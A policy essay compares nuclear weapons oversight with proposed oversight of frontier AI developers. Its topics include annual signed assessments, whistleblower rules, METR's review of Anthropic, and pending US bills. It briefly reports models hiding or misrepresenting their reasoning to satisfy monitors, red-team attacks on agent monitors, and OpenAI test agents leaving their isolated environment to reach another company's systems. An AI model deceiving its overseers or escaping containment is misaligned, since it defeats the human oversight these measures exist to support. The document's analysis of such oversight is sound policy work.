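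The laboratory responsible for a warhead first assesses whether the warhead is safe, is reliable and would perform as intended. NNSA may also set up a "dual validation team" from the rival design laboratory. This team sees all the data from underground tests and from inspections of the stockpile, then does its own calculations and experiments.

A "red team" then challenges the laboratory's assessment and any second opinion from the rival laboratory. The team must include experts from both other weapons laboratories, and it gives its findings to the director of the laboratory under review.

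Each director must report by 1 December to the Energy Secretary and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Energy and Defense departments. The report must state whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test to resolve, summarise the red team's findings, and identify anything that made an accurate assessment harder. The commander of US Strategic Command writes a separate report.

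By 1 February the Energy and Defense Secretaries must send the President each report "without change", along with their own conclusions. The President has until 15 March to forward everything to Congress. If he does not, the directors and the commander must brief the defence committees themselves by 30 March.

Each director signs a letter that accompanies the assessment and, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, reaches the President unaltered. The signature matters because it makes the director personally answerable if the warhead turns out to be faulty, whereas no individual has to answer for a committee's conclusion. A companion law bars officials, including the President's representatives, from punishing a director for giving Congress a professional opinion on the stockpile.

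The unedited route matters because each official who handles a warning might weaken it. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of cutting it or softening it until nobody notices. If *k* officials act independently, the chance that the warning survives is

*P = 0.8ᵏ*

If each official independently leaves a genuine warning intact 80 per cent of the time, the warning has a 41 per cent chance of surviving four officials. Editing still has some value, because officials also remove false alarms. The law therefore lets the Secretaries disagree with a director in their own comments, so that the President can compare the two views.

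The red team has less protection than the director. It gives its full findings to the director, who need only forward a "concise summary" and a discussion of them. So even a director who thinks the team is wrong writes the summary of its argument that goes to the President.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico and other critics object that the directors have a conflict of interest. Since 2006 the director of Los Alamos has also been president of the company that runs it. The company could benefit from a reassuring letter, which would make it look competent, or from an alarming one, which could bring in money to fix problems. The public cannot check for either bias because the law requires the reports to be classified.

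In 2005 *The New York Times* reported that Richard Morse, a former Los Alamos designer, doubted that the W76, a common submarine warhead, would work as intended. The laboratory disagreed, and readers had no way to tell who was right.

A review the following year was more useful to the public. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, examined the laboratories' research on how plutonium ages. It concluded that the plutonium cores of most warhead types would last at least a century, compared with earlier minimum estimates of 45 to 60 years. JASON published this conclusion without the classified data, and the finding weakened the case for replacing the cores quickly.

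### Refusing a task and reporting a fault

Technicians may notice dangers between a director's annual letters. The Energy Department's 2006 worker-safety rule lets contractors' staff refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it could kill or seriously injure them and that there is no time to raise the problem through normal procedures. They may also stop work if they find colleagues exposed to a serious hazard.

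People do use this power. The Safety Board's inspectors at Los Alamos have often described crews pausing a job after something unexpected happened. But pausing a job for an hour takes much less courage than telling managers that their plant is badly designed.

Federal rules also protect contractors' employees who report safety problems or fraud. An employee who is punished for reporting can complain to the department, which can order the contractor to reinstate them and pay lost wages. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The contractor must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

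The department has seldom punished retaliation itself. GAO found in 2016 that it had issued only two violation notices for it in 20 years. Some employees have won in court or settled, usually after years without the job:

- Sandia dismissed Shawn Carpenter, a network security analyst, in 2005. He had traced intruders to China and passed his findings to the Army and the FBI after managers told him to leave the matter alone. A jury awarded him more than $4 million in 2007.
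- Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer, warned in 2010 that tanks at a plant for treating nuclear waste at Hanford, in Washington State, might not mix the waste safely. His employer took him off the project within days and dismissed him in 2013. The department meanwhile halted work on parts of the plant because of technical problems that included mixing. The company settled his case for $4.1 million in 2015.

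Carpenter's case counts against Sandia's claim that contractor staff can speak as "honest brokers". These cases are famous because they went badly, while cases in which a manager listened go unreported. But colleagues deciding whether to speak up have also heard of the famous cases. In 2012 the department's own reviewers found that many people at the Hanford plant were reluctant to raise concerns for fear of retaliation.

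The rules also do little for someone who objects to the purpose of the work. James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article in 2013 arguing for the abolition of nuclear weapons. The laboratory's reviewers had cleared it, but the laboratory then decided it contained classified information. It dismissed him in 2014 and said the dismissal was part of a round of job cuts.

### Employees who fear their own models

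Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The account drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. They said some had hidden or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

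OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic accepted part of the criticism, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people cannot show how common the view is among thousands of staff. A weapons designer who described a warhead's faults to a reporter could go to prison, while AI employees who speak out risk their jobs and sometimes their money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists revealed them.

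Whistleblower protection has improved since then. In 2025 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, that it expected to publish more about its whistleblowing arrangements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to let staff report dangers anonymously, and to update the person who reported every month and the company's directors every quarter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

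SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees who tell a manager, a federal authority or the state's attorney general about a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and training a dangerous model is not usually illegal.

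None of the three companies' safety frameworks gives an ordinary employee the power to stop a training run. The nuclear stop-work rule would be awkward to copy because it depends on hazards that a worker can see. But a similar rule might work when an engineer finds that a model has got around its monitoring.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing in AI to a review by a rival laboratory. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data. METR's staff did not test the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic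 dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up was even more subjective.

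METR's finding that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration is better supported, because METR could compare two documents. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible" the true figure was higher. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The doubt expressed by the people who measured the effect did not reach the people who needed to know about it, which the rule on unedited letters exists to prevent.

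METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence of the overall risk.

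Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The redacted material includes measures of progress in training methods and details of what might slow further progress. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. It is reasonable to keep these details from the public because they might help competitors, but that risk is a much weaker reason to keep them from a government official bound to secrecy.

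METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the company's models. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

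METR has also done work close to red teaming. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents, and in October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. But a reviewer with deep access is another target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed METR's systems.

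### A letter about a model

The signed letter would be the easiest of these devices to copy. The head of safety at an AI company could sign a regular assessment of its strongest models, including those it has not released, and attach the outside reviewers' full findings. Executives could add comments but not change the assessment.

California's SB 53 already provides part of the route by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But it does not require a named scientist to sign the summaries or forbid executives to edit them. Anthropic's November securities filing, which announced that the company had met its threshold for accelerated progress, made individuals accountable. Executives and most of the board must sign such a filing, and investors can sue them if it is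 materially false. But it is addressed to people deciding whether to buy shares, and a company must make one only when it sells securities.

An official who wants the evidence may now have to force the company to hand it over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. A secure route to a public authority would make a subpoena unnecessary and remove much of the reason to redact the version officials read.

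Review by a rival with inside access is harder to arrange in AI. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed, but those models were already on sale. Livermore can study Los Alamos's secret work because the government owns both laboratories' work and is the only buyer of their warheads. An AI company that showed a rival its unreleased models and training methods would give away its competitive advantage. Evaluators such as METR avoid that problem, but they have never trained a frontier model, so they may miss things that a rival's engineers would notice.

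Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The directors' letters rest on the results of more than a thousand nuclear tests. A safety chief's letter would rest on much less evidence, so its most useful part might be a list of whatever kept the signatory from being sure, which the stockpile law also requires.

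## Government oversight of private AI developers

As of December 2026, no federal law requires an American company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. The government relies on a White House task force, the companies' own promises, and an executive order that invites developers to cooperate. Demand for firmer rules grew after July, when OpenAI's test agents left their isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would let officials stop a release.

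### Thirty days with an unreleased model

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a procedure for testing the most capable models before release.

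The procedure begins with classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached it after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the President's science adviser. A developer can ask for a decision while still building the model.

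The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. If a developer wanted to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 November, the government's access could start as early as 2 October. The order does not say how long the partners should have the model before everyone else gets it.

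The 30-day period was a compromise. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). For a company that releases a major model every four months, 90 days is three-quarters of the time between releases, 30 days is a quarter, and 14 days is about an eighth. The actual delay would be shorter, because the company could continue its own tests during that period.

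The order has large gaps. It covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at cyberattacks. It does not specify what officials should do if the results alarm them. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

In practice, developers may have less choice than the order suggests. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the arrangement voluntary in form but pointed to the substantial machinery it creates. Hashim, Irwin and Ford went further in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), writing that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, companies have the burden of a licence without the protections a licensing law would normally provide, such as a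 stated standard, a time limit on the decision and a route of appeal.

### The NSA as examiner and judge

Under the order, the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models have reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. If the tests omit an important kind of attack, the people best placed to notice are those who chose the tests.

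There are good reasons to involve the NSA in testing AI models and to keep the tests secret. Few other organisations know as much about attacking computers, and a developer that saw the tests in advance could train its model to do well or badly on them. But the agency's interest in spying is a reason for somebody else to check its decisions, even if the tests stay secret.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) act as assessors. It names four: MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre for communications and computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, under which outside assessors check a cloud service before the government authorises its use. An extra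 assessor would add time and expense, but these centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the Defense Department.

FFRDCs are well suited to this job in one respect. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They are much less independent of the NSA. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four centres, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The agency would have a say in the future work of any centre that embarrassed it. Testing models could also displace other research, because Congress caps the centres' staff time.

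A centre with a civilian sponsor would be a better choice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, sponsors a cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs. The separation would be incomplete, because MITRE also runs one of the four defence centres, but the assessor would report to a different department.

The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice matters because a bank with early access can repair its software before criminals get a similar tool. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Published criteria would give a rejected hospital or utility grounds to object, and make it harder for a developer to reserve early access for its best customers.

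### An accord and a deadline

The industry accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and other groups wrote to Senate leaders. They welcomed the companies' recent commitments to openness but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

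Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that only legislation could make every company accept them. A voluntary system has the least effect on a developer that declines to join, and that developer may be the one taking the most risk. Its refusal also gives other developers a reason to relax their own rules.

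The White House has since put more pressure on developers. By early October it had unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The name reflects a 29 September order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*). In early December the Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

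A company can sign a contract with an auditor in four weeks, but the auditor can hardly complete a serious audit in that time. METR's study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks and covered only one question. The more important terms of the contract are what the auditor may see, whether the company can edit the findings, and who receives them. An auditor hired in a hurry will have little power to negotiate these terms, especially if the company can hire a more accommodating auditor instead.

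### RAND's four options

Congress could choose a measure stronger than a voluntary request but weaker than a licensing requirement. Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to improve security at AI companies and rated each on how much protection it would give, how widely companies would comply and how much it would burden them.

| Option | Who would run it | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
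| Compulsory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, with outside assessors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and other interested groups | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Each company, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

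Compulsory standards are the only option that would cover every developer of high-risk models. They would also have the best chance of keeping out a hostile state's spies, because the regulator could require expensive defences.

Authorisation for federal use relies on the government's buying power. To sell to federal agencies, a developer would have to write a security plan, hire an approved assessor and accept regular scans for weaknesses. The requirements would be stricter for models that handle more sensitive data. The government could start this without a new law, but it could not make the requirements too strict, because developers could stop selling to federal agencies if compliance cost too much.

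Under industry certification, a committee would review each audit and publish a register of the companies that passed. Developers know which controls are practical, and they may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. But the main penalty for not joining would be a poorer reputation. Voluntary collaboration would have no common rules, though the government would share intelligence about threats and help companies test their defences.

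The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried these options on AI companies. They also cover only security, and a perfectly secured model can still behave dangerously. Mitch and colleagues think the right option depends on how much harm advanced AI could do, and that government-led rules may be justified if that harm could be catastrophic. The executive order is closest to voluntary collaboration.

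### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would move the country towards compulsory standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, they have a similar structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise the testing of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a model | When the check comes |
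|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Before internal use and before release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by refusing approval | Before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, though without binding safety standards | In the July text, a public report before or at release |

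The SAFE AI Act is the strictest proposal and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November and a draft on 2 December. Jacobs describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

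The check before internal use is an important difference because a company can use a model it never sells to build the next one. The company would need a licence under the MONITOR Act only to release something.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests models, limit how fast a developer's models improve or how many inputs, such as computing power, go into building them. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because a developer might not discover that it had exceeded a capability limit until it tested the finished model.

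Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin 18 months after it became law. If the President signed it on 1 March 2027, they would start in September 2028. METR estimated that the pace of progress in Anthropic's models had doubled. At that pace, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

The delay is partly a concession to industry, but it also allows time to write the standards and hire the evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different plan for checks before release, pointed out that the strength of such checks is limited by CAISI's ability to keep up with every new model. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but might lack the evidence to use it until the evaluators were in place. Congress could shorten this gap by requiring developers to admit a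 few evaluators and report incidents from the start, and setting the detailed standards later.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department and publish their assessments of a model's risks (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they used internally. Trahan's revised version, published in November, adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that trains its own successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally co-sponsored the revision.

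Without binding standards, the FRONTIER Act's power to block a model would be awkward to use, because officials would have to explain why a model was too dangerous without being able to point to a rule it had broken. However, standards written in 2027 could soon be obsolete, and a company that met them might still claim to have done enough.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, along with a provision to override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Maria Cantwell proposed principles that include federal testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). A House bill would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a "kill switch" for a model or have it slowed down (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House AI kill switch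 bill unveiled*). Such a switch would not work on a model whose weights were already public, because other people would have copies.

### Who chooses the auditor?

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on private organisations to check models. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that supports this approach, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for fixed rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

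If developers choose their own verifiers, competition among verifiers can make it easier to get a dangerous model approved. Suppose each of five verifiers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that could sound out all five before hiring one would have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one that would pass it, even if none of them were corrupt.

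An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the problem is real and that regulators can reduce it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied private auditors whom factories normally chose and paid to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Auditing AI is harder than measuring pollution, but the same changes would be easy to write into either bill.

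The July version of the FRONTIER Act includes some protection for verifiers' independence. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and the Government Accountability Office would check their independence every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A yearly review might catch a verifier that passed every client, but verifiers would still have a reason to please their clients.

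With only about five frontier developers, the market for auditors may be small. An auditor that lost one developer would lose a fifth of its possible customers, and a reputation for strictness could drive away the others. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent with so few developers to assess. The SAFE AI Act uses government evaluators, who would not need to win business from developers. However, some might hope to work for developers later, and a President or Congress could cut their budget.

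### A hazard scale and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, borrows a hazard scale from nuclear facilities and biosafety, and resident examiners from the supervision of banks and reactors.

A hazard scale for AI should resemble biosafety levels, which take account of the planned work, more than nuclear categories, which depend mostly on the material itself. The same model could need light controls when it summarises documents and strict ones when it runs for days with access to a company's network. Assigning each model to a single class would repeat the mistake the WHO found in laboratories that considered only the pathogen.

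Copying the scale would change little unless someone outside the company also approved the classification, as the Energy Department does for its contractors. Approval would have to be fast because developers update their models often.

Resident examiners have a mixed record in banking. In 2012 more than 100 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none worked in the offices of the investment unit that lost about $6 billion that year, as The New York Times reported. The examiners were concentrated in departments that seemed riskier. Examiners at an AI company could have the same blind spot if they watched its largest training run while a small team gave an existing model dangerous new abilities.

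Examiners can also find problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in 2023, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The reviewers thought supervisors should have acted more forcefully. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had resident inspectors while acid was corroding its reactor lid.

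These failures are arguments for giving examiners wide access and setting a deadline after which an unresolved warning leads to a penalty. They are weaker arguments against having examiners. An examiner who is in the building every day can ask an engineer why a test was cancelled and notice that a worried employee has stopped coming to meetings, both of which a visiting auditor would probably miss.

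Examiners stationed at a company may come to see things as the company does. For this reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant. Rotation would be harder in AI, because each new examiner has to learn systems that change quickly. AI tools could help examiners read logs and code, but examiners should not depend on a model made by the company they are examining.

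### Delay, trade secrets and cost

The technology industry objects to the bills partly because it fears losing confidential information. A June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act included similar audits. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an industry group, warned that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The worry is reasonable, but auditors could reduce the risk by inspecting sensitive material on the developer's own machines and taking away only their conclusions.

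Free-market economists have long complained that established companies often benefit from regulation. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to obtain the rules they want and use them to keep out competitors. Frontier developers can afford a department of compliance lawyers that start-ups cannot. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to address this by covering only companies that spend heavily on AI research, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office.

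Developers can also use their influence to keep the rules weak. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. Hashim favours strict regulation, but the episode supports Stigler's point that a regulated industry will try to write the rules, even when the company has publicly asked for regulation.

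Companies also dislike having to comply with different rules in 50 states. The June draft would have set one national baseline for developing frontier models while leaving states largely free to regulate how people use AI, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Supporters of a single baseline argue that it would reduce duplication and help innovation. Much of that benefit would be lost under the three current bills, which set a minimum that states can exceed. California has already proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, so the differences between states could be large.

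A compromise would be to let one inspection count for both federal and state law, while each kept its own standards. A developer would then have to prepare its evidence only once, and California could still require more than the federal government does. States would have to trust the federal inspectors, which would be easier if the states could see the full reports.

The fines are unlikely to burden the largest developers heavily. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, which is less than 4 per cent of a yearly revenue of $10 billion. A company might pay that to keep a profitable model on the market. An order to withdraw the model would cost it far more, so the arguments over who can block a release matter more than the size of the fines.

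## Proposals for a state-sponsored AI laboratory

The bills before Congress would regulate AI companies but leave them in charge of building frontier models. Other proposals would expand the state's role in the research. They range from giving government scientists access to companies' models to placing all frontier research under one government project.

| Option | Owner of the computers | Owner of the weights | Employer of the staff | Seller of the product |
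|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' models in national laboratories | Government, or the company if scientists use its cloud | The company | The laboratory's contractor | The company |
| A federally funded testing laboratory | The laboratory or a cloud provider | Developers, for the models it tests | A university or non-profit operator | Developers |
| A partnership of allied governments and companies | The partnership | Not settled | Not settled, though companies would supply much of the expertise | Companies, on agreed terms |
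| Gradual control through contracts and security rules | The company or its cloud provider | The company, though officials may restrict access | The company | The company, where officials allow it |
| A single government project | Government | Government | Government or a contractor | Nobody, unless the government permits it |

### Companies' models in government laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at Livermore and Sandia. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, with advice from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. OpenAI therefore has some say in how the weapons laboratories use its model.

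In return, the laboratories can offer data to AI companies, which are running short of good training data. CSIS points out that the laboratories hold decades of scientific records, many never organised. Their simulations of nuclear reactions and ageing materials also produce data that nobody else has. In 2025 Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million to build AI models with industry.

The Genesis Mission is much larger. The White House launched it in November 2025, and the Energy Department leads it. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion by July (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The Energy Department counted 297 projects in the first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis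 Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Darío Gil, the official in charge, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission.

In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). A credit probably costs a company less than the same sum in cash, and scientists who build their work around one company's model may find it hard to switch. The government gets good tools without paying to develop them, but it gains no control over how the companies train or test their models.

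The arrangement may also fall short of what the weapons laboratories want. Ten months after the OpenAI agreement, three researchers working with Los Alamos wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that there was still "little ability to use the most powerful AI models" for many important defence needs (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). They blamed a shortage of computing and slow government purchasing, and proposed an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where large numbers of AI agents would search for new weapons and ways to defeat American defences before an adversary found them. Los Alamos has an obvious stake in this proposal. The search would itself be high-consequence research, since it could produce a design for a new weapon.

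### A national laboratory for testing

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), sponsored by the Commerce Department and run by a university or non-profit. The laboratory would test models, develop ways to measure them and advise on export controls. It might train small models for experiments but would leave frontier models to companies.

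A prototype would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. As a guide to the full version, the proposal cites Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That comes to roughly $186,000 per person to cover salaries, offices and computing. Most federal salaries are capped at close to $200,000, and AI companies often pay people with new doctorates twice that. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service, but not on that budget. The Federation of American Scientists expects that the freedom to publish will still attract some researchers, and notes that senior people have left industry for universities despite drastic pay cuts.

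Setting up the laboratory would also take time. The Commerce Department would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, and recent centres took about 18 months to establish. A company that releases a major model every four months would release four in those 18 months.

A more serious problem is that the laboratory's mission includes both promoting American AI products abroad and identifying their security risks. Much the same conflict ended the Atomic Energy Commission. A testing laboratory would be more credible if another part of the department handled exports.

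### Could a frontier developer become an FFRDC?

The government could go further and ask a frontier developer to become an FFRDC with its current staff, computers and customers. The table applies the main conditions for FFRDC status to the whole company and then to a laboratory split off from it.

| Condition | The whole company | A separate laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Existing suppliers cannot meet the need as effectively | Fails for ordinary models, which agencies can simply buy | Could pass for secret tests or research too dangerous to sell |
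| A mission distinct from other organisations' work | Fails, because the company serves anyone who pays | Could pass |
| A sponsor able to judge the work | Fails at present | Doubtful |
| Full disclosure to the sponsor | Could pass, if the company opened its trade secrets to officials | Could pass |
| No conflicts of interest, and no use of special access to compete | Fails | Could pass, if the separation is strict |
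| Steady government support | Depends on Congress | Depends on Congress |

The ban on using special access to compete is the hardest condition for the whole company to meet. If its engineers tested a rival's unreleased model for the government and noticed a cheaper way to train models, the company would benefit once they returned to work on its next product, even if nobody copied a file. Secret government data would cause a similar problem. Honeywell can keep Sandia's documents away from its other divisions, but a model trained on secret data may retain some of it, and the company would be selling that model to the public.

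The company would therefore have to create a subsidiary with its own board, staff, computers and model weights. The subsidiary's staff should not own shares in the parent and would have to wait before moving back to a product team. Models trained on government data would have to stay in the subsidiary. The parent would keep subscriptions, sales to businesses and commercial training.

This would satisfy the rules, but the parent company would still train its most powerful models outside the government's control. Moving all frontier training into the subsidiary would solve that problem, but the subsidiary would lose the customers who now pay for the training.

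The sponsor's lack of expertise is the other serious obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could judge the laboratory's work. But the Federation's main argument for a new laboratory is that federal hiring rules and pay make it hard for the department to recruit AI experts. CAISI has the same difficulty, so it might supervise experts it could not recruit itself. Exchanging staff with the laboratory would help, although those people would be judging recent colleagues.

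### What would it cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). That is about three times the $31.8 billion that all 41 FFRDCs spent on research and development in the 2025 financial year. However, Fortune (2026) reported that both companies were still losing money in June.

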